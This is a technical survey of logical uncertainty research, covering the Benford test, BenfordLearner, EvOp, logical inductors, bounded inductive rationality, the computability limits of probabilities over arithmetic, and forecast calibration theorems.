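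When k = 3, bit 7 of E is f(7) XOR f(1,000), and bit 1,000 is f(1,000). A program has about 49 steps for bit 7, too few to compute f(7), which takes 128, so the correct probability of a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For bit 1,000 it has about a million steps, enough to compute f(7) but far too few to compute f(1,000), so the correct probability is 1/3. But if f(7) = 0, bits 7 and 1,000 are equal, and a program improves its chance of getting both right by repeating its answer for bit 7, which means it outputs 1 with probability 4/9. If f(7) = 1, it reverses that answer and outputs 1 with probability 5/9. On average, it outputs 1 for bit 1,000 with probability 2/3 × 4/9 + 1/3 × 5/9 = 13/27, or about 0.48, instead of the correct 1/3.

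At each power of ten, the tied program's log loss is on average 0.918 bits lower than that of a program that gives the right probability every time. After ten powers of ten, the tied program is about 580 times as likely to pass step 3, and the advantage keeps growing. So SIA almost always ends up with tied programs, even though the answer for bit 7 was guessed without knowing f(7) and carries no information about bit 1,000.

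If a function like f exists, this argument is strong evidence that SIA converges to the wrong probabilities in this environment. Garrabrant believes that SIA fails on the full list of sentences in the Benford test, and suspects that every method that samples programs by their length and number of correct answers fails in the same way, but acknowledges having no proof of either claim. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposes a repair that applies the procedure repeatedly, but gives no positive results for it.

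### Irreducible patterns

The method that does pass the test estimates a frequency for one kind of question at a time. This makes sense only if those questions have no further pattern that a quick program could use. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues define this condition precisely.

Let S be an infinite set of sentences, each of which ZFC proves or disproves, and suppose that some program can recognize the members of S within the time bound T(N), where N is the number of the sentence in the list. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that every program W that selects members of S within the same time bound satisfies

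|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m.

Here r is the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that W selects, for any m ≥ 3, and k(W) is the length of W in bits. In other words, no quick program can select a part of S in which the long-run frequency differs from p. If the sentences in S alternate between true and false, half of them are true, but S is not an irreducible pattern with probability 1/2, because a short program can select every second sentence and get a frequency of 1.

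The formula on the right comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads strays from its expected value over an endless series of coin tosses. With natural logarithms, the permitted deviation is about 0.12 · c · k(W) after 100 sentences and 0.0016 · c · k(W) after a million. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will select unusual runs by luck. If independent tosses of a coin with probability p decided which sentences are provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. This would no longer be true if the bound shrank any faster as m grows.

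Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301, but the assumption is plausible because the numbers are too large for any known shortcut. The generalized Benford test requires a predictor to converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p.

### Finding the right reference class

The algorithm that passes this test is called BenfordLearner in the posts. To estimate the probability of sentence N, it looks for a reference class, a set of similar sentences in which it can count the true ones. Any sentence belongs to many such sets, and the fraction of true sentences differs between them, so the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them.

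It considers three things together: a candidate probability P, which is a multiple of 1/N; a program X, which defines a reference class containing sentence N; and a program Y, which also accepts sentence N and serves to challenge P. For each combination it goes through the sentences that both X and Y accept, in order, and tries to prove or disprove each within T(N) steps. It stops at the first one it cannot decide. If it has decided Q sentences and a fraction F of them were provable, the combination gets the score

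max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ),

where K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the programs in bits. Low scores favour P. The first term penalizes complicated reference classes. The second is large if the observed frequency differs from P by more than chance would explain. For every P, the algorithm takes the Y that does P the most damage, after choosing the best reply X to each Y. It outputs the P for which this worst score is lowest.

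For example, suppose that program X has 20 bits, Y has 10 bits, and F differs from P by 0.1. The second term is only 0.67 after 10,000 decided sentences. After 100 million it is about 59, which exceeds the length of X and counts heavily against P.

To prove that the winning P approaches p, let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, let Z be the program that recognizes it, and let N be one of its members. If P is the multiple of 1/N just below p, the reply X = Z keeps the score under a fixed constant C against every Y, because no Y can select a part of S with a different frequency. If P differs from p by at least some ε, the challenge Y = Z eventually pushes the score above C for every X. The sentences that X and Z both accept belong to S, so their frequency approaches p and the second term of the score grows without limit. Only an X longer than C bits could delay this growth, and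 then the first term already exceeds C. For large enough N, the winning P therefore lies within ε of p.

The algorithm avoids SIA's mistake because it does not test whether one program got many different answers right together. In Garrabrant's example, the bits at powers of ten form their own reference class with frequency 1/3, and guesses about other bits do not affect it.

The running time is O(T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N)). The four factors of N come from loops over the values of P, the programs Y, the programs X and the earlier sentences. The remaining factor, T(N) · log T(N), is roughly the number of steps needed to simulate a program for T(N) steps. The algorithm is far from practical, although its overhead is small compared with a bound such as 2^N. At N = 1,000, N⁴ is a trillion, and the algorithm considers only programs shorter than log₂ N bits, which means fewer than 10 bits. It cannot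 use a reference class that takes 1,000 bits to describe until N exceeds 2^1,000.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues also leave open what happens to sentences that ZFC neither proves nor disproves. Adding double negations to a sentence repeatedly produces a sequence of sentences with the same meaning. The algorithm's probabilities along this sequence converge to 1 if the original sentence is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable, but they may not converge if it is neither. The algorithm is also not designed to keep related forecasts consistent, for example by making the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to that of φ.

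The rule of stopping at the first undecided sentence is part of the difficulty. The rule is useful because, if true sentences tend to have shorter proofs than false ones have disproofs, a count of everything decided so far would contain too many true sentences. But it also means that a single undecidable sentence permanently ends the count for its class. *Benford Test with Gaps* therefore proposes a test in which each sentence appears to be true with probability p, false with probability q and undecidable otherwise, and the forecasts must approach the range from p to 1 − q. Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that passes this test.

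A stricter version would require convergence to p/(p + q), the frequency of truth among the decidable sentences. No algorithm M can meet this requirement, and the proof uses an environment that refers to M. Start with sentences that are true, false and undecidable a third of the time each, so that M would have to converge to 1/2. Replace the nth sentence φ with "φ, or M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If M went below 3/5 only finitely often, only finitely many sentences would have changed. M would then have to converge to 1/2, and so would be below 3/5 infinitely often after all. If M goes below 3/5 infinitely often, the added clause is true every time. All the sentences are then provable, and M should converge to 1, which it cannot do. (The post gives 2/3 as the required limit in this second case, which would be right if the clause changed only the undecidable sentences.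 The contradiction is the same.)

Vanessa Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) approaches the problem through complexity theory. It begins with a bet on whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Mental arithmetic rules out divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and the known density of primes then gives a probability of 22% to 24%, depending on rounding. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so it is not prime.) In the formal model, questions of size k come from a fixed probability distribution. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other such estimator has a lower expected squared error, apart from a difference that vanishes as k grows. Under suitable conditions, these estimators are calibrated and their probabilities for mutually exclusive events add up. For one choice of the permitted difference, every problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator may consult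 a short "advice" string for each size. The string contains the best program up to a certain length, and that program may be slow or impossible to find. Without advice, optimal estimators exist for problems where an algorithm can quickly generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of the answers, and provably do not exist for some others. An earlier post, *Optimal Predictor Schemes Pass a Benford Test*, proves that a closely related kind of predictor gives nearly constant probabilities on a version of Garrabrant's irreducible patterns.

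### Feedback that comes later and later

*Bounded Solomonoff Induction* distinguishes three levels of difficulty by how long the predictor must wait to check its answers. At the first level, the predictor can compute all the earlier bits of E by the time it has to predict the next one, and Garrabrant considers the problem almost completely solved. At the second, every bit takes a finite time to compute, but the delay can be much longer. Garrabrant reports that one of the most valuable properties achievable at the first level is provably impossible here, and SIA's tendency to tie answers together causes trouble at this level too. At the third, E may never produce some bits, and only predictions of the bits it does produce count. BenfordLearner was designed for the second level and turned out to work at the third.

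*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies the effect of delay in a simpler setting, where outcomes are random and so the right probabilities are well defined. A learner consults a list of forecasters, each of which may abstain on some questions, and tries to follow the best one. The learner's average regret is usually required to tend to zero, but no learner can guarantee this when delays are unbounded.

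The proof uses an environment that tosses a fair coin and uses the result once, tosses a second coin and uses the result ten times, uses the third a hundred times, and so on. The forecasters must make all their predictions about a coin before they see how it landed. The best forecast is always 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A "gambler" instead always forecasts heads with certainty. After five coins there have been 11,111 predictions, 10,000 of them about the fifth coin. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a total loss of about 2,778. If the fifth coin lands heads, the gambler's total loss is at most 1,111, even if the first four all landed tails. If it lands tails, the gambler's total is at least 10,000. Which forecaster has the lower total loss can therefore change with every coin, forever. If the list also includes a gambler who always forecasts tails, no learner can keep its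 average regret low against both, because it would have to favor the correct side on every toss of a fair coin.

Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem for this environment, but the problem returns if the kth coin determines the outcomes of 10^(10^k) predictions. Choosing the weights to suit each environment would amount to giving the predictor the answer in advance.

The algorithm EvOp (short for "eventually optimal") instead compares forecasters on a small selection of their predictions. After selecting a prediction, it waits to learn the outcome before selecting another. In the coin environment it therefore counts each coin only once, so luck on a single coin can no longer cancel all earlier losses. After 100 coins, the gambler has a loss of about 50 and the forecaster who predicts 0.5 has a loss of 25.

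EvOp compares every pair of forecasters in this way, on questions where both make predictions that differ by more than some threshold. It scores each forecaster by its worst comparison, with a handicap for those further down the list, and copies the one with the lowest score. The forecaster being scored also gets a small bonus at each comparison, so the longer a challenger takes to show that it is better, the larger its advantage must be. With this bonus, the score of a forecaster that always gives the right probabilities stays bounded with probability 1, while the score of one that keeps differing from it by some fixed amount goes to infinity. So if some forecaster on the list gives the right probabilities for a subsequence of the questions, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to those probabilities.

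Convergence can be extremely slow. In the coin environment, each new comparison requires a history about ten times longer, so 50 comparisons take about 10^50 predictions. The general bound comes from repeatedly applying a function that combines the delay in feedback with the time until forecasters next disagree. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor say that even "weak" is too generous a word for this bound. If the outcomes come from running arbitrary programs, some never arrive and the bound is infinite.

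The guarantee also requires that a forecaster on the list be exactly right. If the best one is only good, EvOp may not find it. *The Bayes Score Meliorizer* describes an earlier algorithm with a similar weakness. It draws random programs one at a time, and a new program replaces the current favourite if it gave sufficiently higher probabilities to the right answers on the questions both address. Garrabrant sketches a proof that the algorithm learns the frequency of any sequence that looks like flips of a coin with a rational probability of heads. He set the algorithm aside because it probably does worse than some of its own programs when none of them describes the environment well.

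EvOp's theorem is about random outcomes, but the outputs of a computation are fixed. Applying the theorem to them would require a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to every forecaster with a given time bound, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor did not know of a satisfactory one. They also had no reason to expect EvOp's forecasts for logically related statements to be consistent with each other. The logical inductors that Garrabrant and colleagues published later the same year achieve this consistency in the limit, while still giving about 10% to each possible value of a digit of π that they have no time to compute.

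## Logical inductors: beliefs as prices that no fast trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues derive accurate frequencies, consistency between related forecasts and many other properties from the single requirement that no fast program can make unlimited money by betting against the probabilities.

This requirement is a weaker version of the one in an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pointed out that a bookmaker can sell anyone whose probabilities break those laws a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. The argument demands too much when applied to logical facts, because the bookmaker only needs to know one theorem that the other person has not yet worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore count only betting strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time, meaning that the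 number of steps it takes on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n.

### Sentences as shares

The predictor is an algorithm that publishes a list of prices every day. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of one share on day n. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. The predictor must trade with anyone who asks, buying or selling shares at the listed price.

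The environment is a deductive process, which adds finitely many sentences each day to a list of established ones. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The prices do not affect the process. The market is meant to price sentences sensibly long before they are proved.

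A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day in polynomial time. The strategy is a formula that calculates how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell from all prices up to and including that day's. The formula may combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two numbers and the operation 1/max(1, x). These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the number of shares traded only slightly.

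One simple trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share in φ and sells a tenth of a share in "not not φ". The two shares must end up with the same value, so the trader gains one cent whether or not φ is true. Unlike the hypotheses in the Solomonoff mixture, which all have to predict the data, a trader can improve the prices by correcting one inconsistency, without interpreting the sentences.

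Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's unsettled shares by considering every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not". An assignment is a plausible world on day n if it makes every sentence established by then true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

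Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader will have risked $10 by then. From that day on, every share it holds is worth $1 in every plausible world, so its net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose it buys ten shares in each of two such sentences, φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process later establishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

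### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm has three parts.

The first part sets prices against a single trader, given that trader's strategy for the day. It uses a rule that adjusts any list of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Because the strategy is continuous, the rule is continuous too, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world.

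For example, if a trader buys 2(0.7 − x) shares in a sentence at price x, the fixed point is 0.7, the price at which the trader does not trade. If the trader buys one share at every price, the fixed point is 1.

The exact fixed point may not be rational, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than $1.

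The second part limits a trader's losses to a budget of b dollars by scaling down any order that could take them beyond b in some plausible world. It does not change the orders of a trader whose losses would never have reached b.

The third part combines all polynomial-time traders into one "trading firm". It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial and stops the program when it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows. The kth trader joins on day k. The firm runs each trader with every whole-number budget b and gives that copy's orders the weight 2^(−k−b). The possible losses of all the copies together come to at most

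Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = $2,

where the sum runs over all k and b.

If the third trader could exploit the market while never losing more than $5, the firm would hold 1/256 of that trader's position, and its gain from that share would also be unlimited. The rest of the firm loses at most $2, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the first part of the algorithm sets prices so that the firm never gains as much as $1. Hence no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

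Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but give no figure for it. The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices. For each list of prices it tries, the search may have to check every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the day's orders. With 50 sentences, there are about 10^15 assignments.

### Two traders that force the market to learn

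The proofs of the other properties mostly follow one plan. If the market lacked the property, some trader could exploit it.

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of some sentence φ instead kept moving between two levels, for example below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. Its trades must change gradually with the price, so it starts buying when the price falls to 45 cents and holds a full share by 40, then starts selling when the price rises to 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. It gains at least 10 cents per swing. Since it never holds more than one share, its net worth never falls below −50 cents, while its gains have no limit.

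Prices that converge are not necessarily useful before the truth is known. For example, let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4). A program can write down each φₙ quickly but cannot check it. The sensible price for φₙ on day n is 10 cents.

The theorem needs a definition of "looks random". A weighting gives each day n a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, using a formula of the kind that traders use, and its weights must add up to infinity. It can pick out every third day, for instance, or the days on which some price is high. Let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every weighting,

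Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ → p,

where both sums run over the days i up to n. In that case Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

To see why, suppose that the price on day n keeps falling to 5 cents or less, although the frequency is 10%. A trader buys on those days, again phasing in its purchases as the price drops from 7.5 cents to 5. Its purchases are themselves a weighting, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay out. A thousand shares cost at most $75 and return about $100. To limit its losses, the trader never holds more than one unsettled share. Checking whether an earlier share has been settled may take a long time, so it spends only a few steps on this each day. It always finds the answer eventually, and then buys again. If the price were too high, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

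This also covers the first-digit questions of the Benford test, provided they are pseudorandom in this sense. A sequence of theorems is the special case p = 1. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no single proof covers all inputs. Running the program on input n proves the sentence "The program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", but the run might take a billion years. The market still learns to price the nth such sentence near $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could start to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones.

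The prices of related sentences also become consistent with each other. In the same example, the sum of the day-n prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" approaches $1 as n grows, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three. This happens even if the prices don't indicate which of the three is true.

If the axioms do not refute a sentence φ, its limiting price P∞(φ) must be positive. If the price tended to zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would exploit the market by spending at most $1 in total on an ever-growing number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price is at least C · 2^(−K(φ)) for some constant C, so simpler sentences have a higher minimum. If the language contains symbols b₁, b₂,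 … that the axioms do not constrain, the limiting prices can serve as forecasts of a sequence of bits, and these forecasts strictly dominate the Solomonoff mixture.

### Calibration and bias

The coin environment in which learners with delayed feedback fail has an arithmetic counterpart. It is a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even". The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but the fraction of sentences that are true never converges as the list grows. No theorem can therefore guarantee that the fraction of true sentences among those priced at 50 cents tends to one half.

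The theorems about calibration take account of this. They concern sequences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down in polynomial time and in which the axioms prove or disprove every sentence. For a weighting w, define the bias up to day n as

Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

with both sums over the days i up to n.

**Recurring unbiasedness.** For every weighting of the kind defined above, 0 is a limit point of Bₙ, meaning that Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. So if Bₙ converges, it converges to 0.

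**Recurring calibration.** Let a < b be rational numbers. Let the weight wᵢ be 0 when the price Pᵢ(φᵢ) is outside [a, b], 1 when it is inside by at least δᵢ, and linear in between. The margins δᵢ are positive rational numbers that a program can compute in polynomial time. If the weights sum to infinity, the weighted frequency of truth has a limit point in [a, b], so if the frequency converges, its limit is in [a, b].

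**Unbiasedness from feedback.** Let f be a strictly increasing function with f(n) > n, and suppose a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose also that w gives weight only to days of the form f(n), and that a program can determine in O(f(n + 1)) steps whether the sentence for day f(n) is true. Then Bₙ converges to 0.

The third theorem guarantees convergence only on days far enough apart for a program to check each answer before the next forecast is due. If the nth sentence takes 2^n steps to check, days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 are far enough apart, and the next is day 2^65,536.

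Unbiasedness is a stronger property than calibration. A forecaster that assigns 80% to each sentence in a group is calibrated if 80% of them are true. But if a fast program can tell the true sentences from the false ones, it can give weight only to the true ones, and under that weighting the forecaster's probabilities are too low.

On the clusters, the price on day n still tends to 50 cents if nobody can predict the digits quickly, even though the running frequency of truth keeps swinging. This follows from a version of the pseudorandomness theorem, proved by Garrabrant and colleagues, that requires the frequency to converge only for "patient" weightings. A weighting is patient if, for a suitable f, the total weight it gives to the days from n to f(n) never exceeds some fixed bound. Such a weighting can count each cluster about once, much as EvOp does with its coins.

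### Sentences about the market's own prices

The market's algorithm is computable, so sentences of arithmetic can describe it, and the market has to price them. For example, each day n has a statement of the form "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". For any such sequence of statements, the market comes to price each one near $1 if it is true and near $0 if it is false, except when the price of φₙ is within a margin of a or b that shrinks to zero as n grows. The market learns to do this from experience with such statements, without running a copy of itself.

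A logical inductor's prices also come to match its expectations of its own future prices. For any function f like the one in the feedback theorem, today's price of φₙ approaches today's expected value of its price on day f(n). For example, the market cannot keep pricing sentences at 30 cents indefinitely if the expected value of their prices tomorrow averages 50 cents.

A second theorem concerns trust. Let I be a quantity that is 0 if the future price of φₙ is at most p and rises to 1 as that price passes p by a small margin. Write Eₙ for the market's expected value on day n, and treat φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. As n grows,

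Eₙ(φₙ · I) ≥ p · Eₙ(I),

apart from an error that tends to zero. Roughly, if the market supposes that it will later price a sentence above 95 cents, it already gives that sentence at least 95% under the supposition. I has to rise gradually. If φₙ is the statement "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents", then supposing that the price will be at least 50 cents makes φₙ false, and the market should give it a probability near zero.

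Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below p". Kurt Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences makes χₙ a statement of arithmetic. Such statements resemble the sequences that defeat a given predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n, Pₙ(χₙ), tends to p.

When p = 0.5, no price is correct, because a price below 50 cents makes the sentence true and any other price makes it false. One trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. A second trader instead buys (0.5 − x)/0.01 shares at price x, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold.

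| Price | Value of the share | Gain of the trader that jumps | Order of the gradual trader | Gain of the gradual trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $1 | $0.60 | buys 1 | $0.60 |
| $0.499 | $1 | $0.501 | buys 0.1 | $0.050 |
| $0.4999 | $1 | $0.5001 | buys 0.01 | $0.005 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | none | $0 |
| $0.60 | $0 | $0.60 | sells 1 | $0.60 |

The trader that jumps gains at least 50 cents at any price. If the rules allowed this trader, no market could meet the criterion. The gradual trader gains almost nothing when the price is close enough to 50 cents. Traders can make their strategies steeper from day to day, but the algorithm takes each day's strategies as input before it sets the prices, so it can always set the price closer to 50 cents.

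If the price were more than some fixed amount away from 50 cents on infinitely many days, a gradual trader would exploit the market, so the price must converge to 50 cents. It cannot be exactly 50 cents every day, because all the sentences would then be false and a trader could profit by selling one share after another. The price must fall just below the threshold on some days and not on others, in a pattern that no fast trader can predict. Recurring unbiasedness implies that the fraction of true sentences has a limit point at one half, or at 80% if p = 0.8.

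The diagonal argument still applies here. A slower program can compute the market's price for day n and determine whether χₙ is true, so it predicts every one of these sentences correctly, while the market's log loss stays close to one bit per sentence. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic therefore cannot run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could compute the day's price in advance and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, which satisfies the continuity rule. By waiting for each share to settle before placing the next order, the trader would gain at least 50 cents every time.

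### Objections: the long run, the cost and the choice of actions

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Someone could set every price to zero for the first billion days without violating the criterion. The criterion therefore implies nothing about how good the prices are on any particular day.

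No algorithm can fully remove this weakness. Suppose a computable function took any sentence and any price level below $1, and gave a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that is at or below some level after the day given for that level. A theorem has a proof, and a sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below $1, so one of the searches must succeed. But no algorithm can decide this for all sentences of arithmetic, so no such function exists. Useful bounds could still exist for particular kinds of sentence.

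Garrabrant and colleagues respond to the objection that logical induction takes too much computation by comparing it with the Solomonoff mixture. That mixture is incomputable, but its basic method of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical statistics. They suggest trying logical induction on a limited subject, with a set of very fast traders and approximate market prices. The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list, although a market built against weaker traders learns fewer patterns. The theorems do not establish whether such a system would predict well, so this would have to be tested empirically.

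A logical inductor also cannot choose what to do, including what to think about, so someone interested only in Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct its computing time to that question. An agent that used the market to choose between actions would need to estimate what would happen if its program output each possible action. But the program will output only one, and the statements that it outputs any of the others are false statements of arithmetic, whose prices tend to zero. A conditional probability is a ratio of two prices, and when both tend to zero, the theorems do not guarantee that the ratio is sensible.

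FairBot is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs when each can read the other's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that bounded versions of FairBot distinguish only between finding the proof within their budget and not finding it. It presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that have been neither proved nor disproved.

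Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address action directly in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and states the reward it expects, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a fast program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
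- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its advice often enough to show that it breaks its promises, with a total shortfall that grows without limit.

Suppose one option always pays 0.4 and the other pays 1 if some remote digit of π is even and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis recommends the second option and promises 0.49. If the digits look random, following this advice earns 0.5 on average, so tests never produce a growing shortfall. By the second condition, the hypothesis can promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely often, so the estimate is at least 0.49 from some point on. By the first condition, the agent then earns at least that much on average.

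Such an agent judges options by trying them, so it does not need to evaluate false statements about its own output. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer construct one by holding an auction for each decision, in which the winning hypothesis pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. They also prove a result about which outcomes several such agents can settle on when they play a game repeatedly. The theory shares the main weakness of logical induction, which is that its conditions concern only the long run. It also assumes that decisions keep coming, so that trying a bad option does no lasting harm.

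### How far computable beliefs about arithmetic can go

The prices on each day are computable, but the limiting prices are not. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, determine how close to computable such a system of probabilities can be. They start from Hilary Putnam's demands that a formal theory of induction have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that are accessible. They require a rich language to contain at least arithmetic, and they treat computability as the ideal of accessibility.

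In 1982, the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed giving every truth of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could, truth could be defined within arithmetic as having probability 1, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability that every number has some property to equal the limit of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Together with the ordinary laws of probability and certainty about the theorems of Peano arithmetic, this condition forces every arithmetical sentence to have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

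They therefore drop the condition and keep two requirements. Every theorem has probability 1, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. Some limit-computable functions satisfy both. One construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0. Mixtures of such functions, built from different starting assumptions, can learn from evidence.

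No computable function satisfies the two requirements. If one did, a program could go through the sentences, choosing each sentence or its negation so that everything chosen so far had positive joint probability. At least one of the two always qualifies, and the program could identify it by computing the probability precisely enough. The chosen sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which contradicts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No program can approximate the probabilities from below either. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a rising lower bound for one gives a falling upper bound for the other, and together these bounds would make the function computable.

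The limiting prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic satisfy both requirements, so this result applies to them. They are limit computable, and Mercier and colleagues show that this is the best possible. They also violate Gaifman's condition. The sentence "No proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has n or fewer symbols" has a limiting price of $1 for every n, but "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

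The prices on a given day do escape, because they fail the first requirement. On any day, the algorithm gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences, so almost all theorems have a price of zero.

Mercier and colleagues regard limit-computable probabilities as useless in practice because nobody knows at any finite stage how far the current value is from the limit: "a miss here is as good as a mile." The objection also applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. But the theorems about pseudorandom sequences and related sentences concern the price of the nth sentence on day n, which a program can compute. The functions that Mercier and colleagues construct have no such guarantees. Part of the objection still stands, because nobody can tell in general how large n has to be for the guarantees to hold.

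Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logical relations without knowing every theorem from the start. They suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" can conclude B. They do not discuss logical inductors, whose daily prices already provide much of what they ask for.

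## Calibration when the environment sees the forecast

A logical inductor's prices affect only the few sentences that refer to them. Statisticians and game theorists have studied forecasting under the harsher assumption that every outcome may depend on the forecasts. In their model, a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day, and an opponent called Nature then decides whether it rains. Both players remember everything that has happened, and neither has a limit on computing time. Nature can make accurate forecasts impossible, so the forecaster aims only for calibration, which means, for example, that it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%.

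### A Bayesian is certain of being calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who starts with a probability distribution Π over all possible weather sequences and announces, each day, the probability of rain given everything observed so far. Dawid calls this forecaster coherent because the forecasts obey the laws of probability. To test them, someone selects a set of days. The decision to include a day may use anything known the day before, including the forecast, but not the day's weather. Let pₖ be the fraction of rainy days among those selected up to day k, and πₖ the average forecast on the same days. Dawid's theorem states that, with probability 1 under Π,

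pₖ − πₖ → 0

if the number of selected days grows without limit. Selecting the days with forecasts close to 30% gives calibration at 30%.

The theorem holds because, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's outcome (1 or 0) minus that day's forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before. These differences behave like winnings in a fair game, so their average tends to zero.

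The theorem only describes what the forecaster believes, and Dawid considered its implications destructive for the theory of coherence. Suppose the forecaster states a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature, and for years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. A sensible person would start naming higher temperatures, but a coherent forecaster who has seen all these results cannot, because under Π each comparison is an independent toss of a fair coin and past results carry no information about the next one.

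### No deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. A forecaster will be miscalibrated if the probability of rain is f(x) whenever the forecast is x, and f(x) never equals x. For example, f could add 0.5 to every forecast below 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from every other, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 20%. The function f must be discontinuous, because a continuous one would have a fixed point, and the forecaster could be calibrated by announcing that value every day.

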